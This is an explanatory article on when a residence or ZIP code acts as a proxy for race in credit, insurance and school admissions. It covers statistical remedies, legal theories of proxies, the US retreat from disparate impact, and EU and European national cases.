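The table below compares the main remedies, using the example in which Southside adds 1 point of risk. Typical error is the root-mean-square difference between people's predicted and true risks. The fourth column shows how much higher the prediction is for someone in Southside than for a member of the same group in Northside. The correct difference is 1 point.

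| Model | Predictions in Northside and Southside | Typical error | Extra risk predicted in Southside | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and location included | A: 10% and 11%; B: 5% and 6% | 0 points | 1 point | 5.6 points |
| Race left out | 6% and 10% | 2.0 points | 4 points | 2.4 points |
| Race averaged out | 7.5% and 8.5% | 2.5 points | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Race and location left out, or the areas merged | 8% and 8% | 2.8 points | 0 points | 0 points |

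The most accurate model has the largest gap and gives neighbours different scores because of their race. Removing location closes the gap but produces the largest errors, and it assigns people in Northside a risk that comes from living in Southside. Averaging measures the effect of the address correctly and treats neighbours alike, but it underestimates the risk of everyone in A and overestimates the risk of everyone in B by 2.5 points.

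Averaging can also widen a gap. The hypothetical lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood but strongly favours the high-income neighbourhood. Averaging would raise the predicted gap for this lender from 18.4 points to 20, when the actual gap is 10, because it removes what was left of the preference for the disadvantaged group and keeps the full effect of neighbourhood.

Lindholm and colleagues prove that a model can avoid proxy discrimination and still produce different average prices for two groups, and that it can produce equal average prices while still relying on proxies. A regulator should therefore prefer averaging if it wants Southside's residents to pay only for Southside's risks. If it wants both groups to pay the same on average, it will sometimes have to accept prices that don't match an area's risks.

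## When does the law treat location as a forbidden proxy?

US law forbids lenders from choosing ZIP codes to avoid Black borrowers. The law is much less settled when a model avoids the same ZIP codes without anyone intending it, and since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing rules that could cover such a model. The European Union's top court has treated two place-based policies as possible ethnic discrimination, and France bans discrimination based on place of residence itself.

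### What makes a proxy wrongful

Suppose a bank's race-blind model learns that people in certain ZIP codes repay less often, and the bank then turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) calls this case "unintentional redlining" and uses it to test several accounts of what makes one trait a proxy for another.

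Under US constitutional law, discrimination requires intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, at a time when 97.7 percent of veterans were men. The court held that the law did not discriminate by sex unless the legislature had adopted it "because of" the harm to women, and not merely "in spite of" it. By the same reasoning, a bank uses location as a proxy for race if it refuses to lend in a ZIP code to keep out Black borrowers, but not if it refuses because house prices there are falling, even if it knows the residents' race.

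This view is appealing because it blames people only for what they intend, but it implies that almost no machine-learning model uses a proxy. The bank's model in unintentional redlining would not, because nobody intended to discriminate. A bank could even avoid liability by letting software find the ZIP codes that its managers would once have picked by hand.

A test based on strong correlation would catch that bank. Refusing everyone in an area that is 98 percent Black has much the same effect as refusing Black people there, whatever the reason, and an outsider can measure the correlation from census data. But the test also catches the insurer that charges more in a low-lying ZIP code because houses there flood. The test has no obvious cutoff either, as Barocas noted. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds that courts have applied no consistent standard.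 They have called geography and ancestry proxies for race, but have declined to say the same of pending criminal charges or of hairstyles closely associated with Black people.

Prince and Schwarcz look instead at why the input is useful. Their example is a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but finds that members of a Facebook support group for a genetic disease tend to die younger. Location could play the same role if families moved near the only hospital that treats the disease and the insurer charged more in that ZIP code. The ZIP code would be standing in for the forbidden information if it no longer improved the insurer's predictions once the insurer knew who had the gene.

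This account separates the flood premium from a real proxy, which correlation alone can't do. Hellman objects that it misses unintentional redlining, because ZIP code also correlates with wealth and income and so would still help to predict repayment after controlling for race. That objection works against a strict version that requires the link with race to explain all of the input's usefulness. Prince and Schwarcz's own definition requires the link to explain it only "at least in part". Under that definition, the bank's ZIP codes probably count as proxies, but so does nearly every location feature in a segregated city, unless the model's other inputs already contain whatever information race would add. A regulator could avoid choosing between these versions by objecting only to the extra weight that Pope and Sydnor's averaging method removes.

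Other theories define a proxy by its history. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson argues that a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against a protected group. This explains why a ZIP code seems more troubling than the first letter of a surname. But Johnson does not require any present correlation, which has an odd consequence. If an insurer charges more in a formerly redlined district because decades without credit left the buildings in poor repair, the district might still be a proxy for race even if most of the people paying the higher price are now white. And if a minority group settled in a suburb by choice, the suburb would not be a proxy for that group, however high the correlation.

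Hellman thinks all these accounts describe ways people really use the word "proxy", so examples alone can't show which is correct. The useful question is whether the law should treat a decision based on location as if it were based on race. If it did, the decision would not automatically be illegal, but it would need the stronger justification the law demands for using race.

Whether the law treats location as a forbidden proxy depends partly on how discrimination is defined. Only deliberate proxies can count if discrimination requires a person to take race as a reason for acting, but a model can discriminate too if it is enough that race causes the worse treatment. Hellman takes the causal view, and adds that race is protected because treating people differently by race is especially likely to demean them. So a rule that singles out a neighbourhood widely known as Black might be a proxy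 in Hellman's sense, while a rule based on distance from a fire station might not be, even if both exclude the same number of Black residents.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* also argues that statistics cannot settle what counts as a proxy. Its main concern is that when the law leaves the term undefined, the decision passes from judges to the programmers who choose which columns to delete. These programmers often decide by intuition and without having to give reasons.

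### A disparate impact claim, step by step

Disparate impact law avoids some of this argument because a claim can succeed without proof that location is a proxy. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out the usual test in a 2013 regulation under the Fair Housing Act. According to the National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*, the regulation defines discriminatory effects and what can justify them, and assigns the burden of proving each.

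Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants with similar finances apply to a mortgage lender whose model uses ZIP codes:

| Model | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ZIP codes | 600 | 750 | 15 points |
| Without ZIP codes | 690 | 740 | 5 points |
| With local house-price trends instead of ZIP codes | 670 | 745 | 7.5 points |

1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The 15-point gap is not enough by itself. Comparing the first two rows shows that ZIP codes add 10 points to it.
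2. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. It might show that ZIP codes improve its forecasts of how much it would recover by selling a house after a default.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm. If house-price trends predict losses as well as ZIP codes do, the lender has no good reason to keep the wider gap.

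Many claims fail at the first step, as the case over Amoco's ZIP code ratings did. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities*, a case about where Texas placed subsidised housing, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also told lower courts to insist on "robust causality", so that landlords and lenders are not held liable for disparities they did not create.

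A real proxy can pass the second step. A lender could defend its race-blind predictions for Northside and Southside by showing they are correct on average, even if location is useful only because it reveals group membership. Barocas and Selbst raised the same concern about employment law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. The applicants could propose averaging race out as the less harmful alternative, though training on race carries legal risks.

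A ZIP code that predicts losses only because of local house prices is not a proxy for race in the strict sense, but the lender in the table would still lose the case if it refused to adopt the equally accurate alternative.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so its effect depends on which statute covers the decision:

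| Decision | Main federal statute | Disparate impact claims in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, home sales and rentals | Fair Housing Act | Available, because the Supreme Court recognised them in 2015 |
| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Rejected by a federal regulation since July 2026, which is under challenge in court |
| Hiring | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Available, because Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991 |
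| Programmes that receive federal money | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Closed to private plaintiffs since 2001, and agencies are dropping their own rules |

The largest completed change is in credit. The regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate impact, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

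The same rule makes some older forms of redlining harder to challenge. The regulation also forbids lenders to discourage people from applying. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, notes that this ban had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping branches and advertising out of Black communities. The new version focuses on statements that show intent to discriminate, and a bank that never opens a branch in a Black neighbourhood may not have made one.

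Mortgage lenders gain less from the rule than other lenders, because the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) predicts that the rule will mainly affect credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some small business lending. If a card company's model lowered credit limits by ZIP code and nobody had intended a racial effect, a customer challenging the cuts would now have to persuade a court that the Bureau has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

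Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The administration cites this decision to argue that earlier agencies stretched civil rights laws too far, but it also means that courts owe no deference to the Bureau's new reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers asked a federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule. This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

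In housing, HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its 2013 test and leave the standard entirely to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). In August it added a proposal covering organisations it funds, with comments open until October 9. It had not finalised either proposal by early December. Repeal would remove a clear statement of the three steps, but not the right to sue. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, therefore advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

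Rules for recipients of federal money are more exposed to changes in agency policy, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Claims about unintended effects have depended on federal agencies ever since. The Justice Department dropped its disparate impact rule in December 2025, and the Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A HUD rule still forbids recipients from choosing sites for housing and other facilities with a discriminatory purpose "or effect", but HUD's August proposal would also delete "or effect" from that rule.

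### Does the test force people to consider race?

The main argument for these changes is that disparate impact law itself encourages discrimination. HUD (2026) argues in its August proposal that an organisation can't know whether its rules have unequal effects without studying people's race. HUD says fear of a lawsuit then pushes the organisation to adjust its results to narrow the gap between groups, which the Constitution forbids when the adjustment is based on race.

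The argument is stronger for some remedies than for others. A lender that gave Black applicants extra points to close a gap would treat people differently by race. The lender in the example only has to replace ZIP codes with house-price trends, and its new model would treat applicants of different races alike if they had the same finances and the same kind of house. The lender would still have chosen that model partly because of its racial effects, and courts have not settled whether that motive is a problem when the resulting rule is neutral.

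State law has not followed the federal retreat. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It states that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and that disparate impact remains enforceable under federal and state law. It adds that looking at effects can expose well-disguised deliberate discrimination. This matters for location because a bank that wants to avoid Black borrowers can always give another reason for avoiding their ZIP codes. The guidance creates no new obligations, and the attorneys general are defending their own powers, but they can bring cases under their states' laws whatever the federal agencies do.

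New Jersey has gone furthest, with disparate impact rules that took effect in late 2025. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to stop them. Its lawyers called the rules "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026). The association argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026). If a court accepts that argument, similar laws in other states could be at risk. The federal changes leave in place separate state rules for insurance, such as those in Colorado and New York.

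### When location is chosen to help a group

In July 2025 the Justice Department sent federal agencies a memorandum with guidance for organisations that receive federal money. It lists "geographic targeting" among the neutral criteria that can act as unlawful proxies if an organisation adopts them intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A university might do this by recruiting in certain neighbourhoods because it wants more Black students. The guidance does not bind courts.

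Together with the retreat from disparate impact, this makes intent decisive. The administration sees no violation of Title VI when a race-blind model happens to exclude applicants from mostly Black ZIP codes, but it does see one when a university picks the same ZIP codes to find Black applicants. Hellman points out that the case law does not clearly support the second part of this position. The Supreme Court has said that a neutral rule must have a discriminatory intention to be treated as a racial one, but it has not said that an intention to increase diversity is enough.

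Courts have considered this question in cases involving two school systems. In 2020 Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a highly selective public school. It reserved places for the top 1.5 percent of pupils at each middle school and considered factors such as family poverty when filling the remaining places. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 percent to 54 percent in a year. A group of parents sued, arguing that the county had used middle schools as a proxy for race.

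In 2023, the regional federal appeals court ruled two to one for the county. The majority concluded that the policy had not harmed Asian American pupils as a group, because they made up about 49 percent of applicants but received 54 percent of offers. It also found no evidence that the county had meant to harm them.

Boston used ZIP codes directly in admissions to its three selective schools. For 2021–22, when the pandemic had made the usual exam impractical, it gave 20 percent of the places to the pupils with the best grades citywide. It divided the other 80 percent among ZIP codes according to how many school-age children lived in each, and filled each ZIP code's share by grades. Pupils from the ZIP codes with the lowest family incomes chose first. The white share of admissions fell from 40 to 31 percent and the Asian American share from 21 to 18 percent.

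The evidence of hostile motives was stronger in Boston, because two members of the school committee had exchanged text messages disparaging white residents of one neighbourhood. The city still won on appeal in 2023. White and Asian American pupils continued to receive a larger share of places than their share of the city's school-age population, and the court held that a policy without a disparate impact could not be unlawful discrimination.

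Both decisions depended on the choice of baseline. Compared with the pool of applicants, Asian Americans in Fairfax did 5 points better than average, but they did 19 points worse than the previous year. Using the old policy as the baseline would make almost any attempt to widen access look harmful to whichever group did best before. But using the applicant pool, as the courts did, also has a serious weakness. As Justice Samuel Alito objected, it would let a school board deliberately cut a successful group's share, as long as the group stayed ahead.

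The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, in February and December 2024. Between those dates, a federal appeals court in New York allowed a similar challenge to proceed. New York City had limited an admissions programme to pupils from high-poverty schools, and the court held that individual Asian American pupils who were excluded might have a claim even if Asian Americans did well overall. So whether schools can legally select pupils by location to help a racial group may depend on which part of the country they are in. The administration has also continued to pressure Fairfax, where the Education Department opened its own investigation in May 2025.

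### Roma and "non-Western" neighbourhoods in EU law

The European Union's Court of Justice has been more willing to treat a rule about a place as a rule about its residents. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ mounted the meters in one mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, on pylons six or seven metres above the ground, where customers could not read them. In other districts it put them at about 1.7 metres. CHEZ said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections.

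A shopkeeper in the district complained, and in 2015 the court, treating her as not Roma, held that she could still claim ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours, for the same reason. A rule that targets an ethnic group through its neighbourhood always affects some people outside that group, and a company could otherwise cite them as proof that ethnicity played no part in the rule. US lawsuits over location face the same difficulty.

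The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges. The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had adopted or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. As signs of this, the court pointed to the company's statements that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, its failure to produce evidence of damage and its decision to raise every meter in the district, including those of customers who had never tampered with one. If the practice was not direct discrimination, CHEZ would have to show that no less offensive measure would have protected its network.

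These signs are easier to find when a company's managers explain their decisions. They would be harder to find in a model that raised prices in a Roma district simply because past losses were higher there. The court did not require intent, but it did look for a connection between the decision and ethnicity. An algorithmic case might therefore depend on whether a judge accepts a statistical connection as enough.

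Denmark's housing law explicitly links location to residents' origin. It classifies areas with at least 1,000 residents as vulnerable if they do badly on at least two of four measures: employment, education, income and criminal convictions. If more than half of the residents are also immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants, the area becomes a "parallel society". After five years in that category it becomes a "transformation area", where housing associations must reduce family public housing to 40 percent of all homes by 2030. They can sell or demolish buildings to do so, and some tenants have lost their leases.

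Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the law. In *C-417/23*, decided in December 2025, the Court of Justice did not strike the law down, but held that it could be direct discrimination if it treats residents worse because of the ethnic origin of most people in the area. If the Danish courts find no direct discrimination, they must consider whether the law indirectly disadvantages certain ethnic groups and, if so, whether promoting integration justifies the loss of people's homes.

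The role of ethnicity is unusually easy to isolate in the Danish rule. Two areas can have the same unemployment, education, income and crime, yet only the one with more non-Western residents has to reduce its housing. The rule is closer to the US Federal Housing Administration's block maps than to a hidden proxy, because it explicitly counts non-Western residents. Denmark's best reply is that "non-Western" covers people from many countries with no common ethnicity. But if that reply were accepted, a law could escape a ban on ethnic discrimination by disadvantaging several ethnic groups at once.

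### Laws that restrict the use of addresses

In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on a credit-scoring case in which the lender Svea Ekonomi had refused a man credit to buy building materials online. The company had scored him using his age, sex, first language and place of residence. It had not examined his income, and he had no record of missed payments. He would have scored high enough to get the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

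The tribunal found discrimination and prohibited the company from continuing the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000. It objected that the company had judged the man by how often *other* people with his characteristics failed to pay. The same objection would apply to most uses of location in lending, including uses unconnected with ethnicity. But the tribunal considered the four characteristics together, so the decision doesn't show that it would have rejected a score that combined an address with a proper check of the applicant's finances.

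Germany has taken a narrower approach. In 2009 it adopted a rule that companies may not base a credit score exclusively on address data, and it kept the rule in its 2017 data protection act. Companies must also tell people beforehand if they plan to use an address. Because the rule does not limit how much weight the address gets, a company can avoid the ban by adding a single other input, such as age. In 2023 the EU court questioned whether this part of the German act complied with European data protection law. The government proposed in 2024 to ban addresses from such scores altogether, but the parliamentary term ended before the bill passed.

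France made place of residence a protected characteristic in February 2014, alongside ethnicity, sex and religion. Refusing someone a job or a service because of where they live is punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. A claimant doesn't need to show that the address is a proxy for race or any other characteristic, so an employer that rejected applicants for living in a notorious suburb could not defend itself by showing that it would have rejected a white resident too. This helps claimants in practice because France tightly restricts the collection of data on race.

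A drawback of this approach is that it protects everyone's address equally, including those of people in wealthy districts who face no disadvantage. French law partly addresses this with an exception for measures that help residents of particular areas, if the aim is to promote equal treatment. A programme that recruits from poor suburbs is therefore lawful in France, while a similar programme in the United States could come under suspicion if its organisers chose the suburbs because of who lives there.
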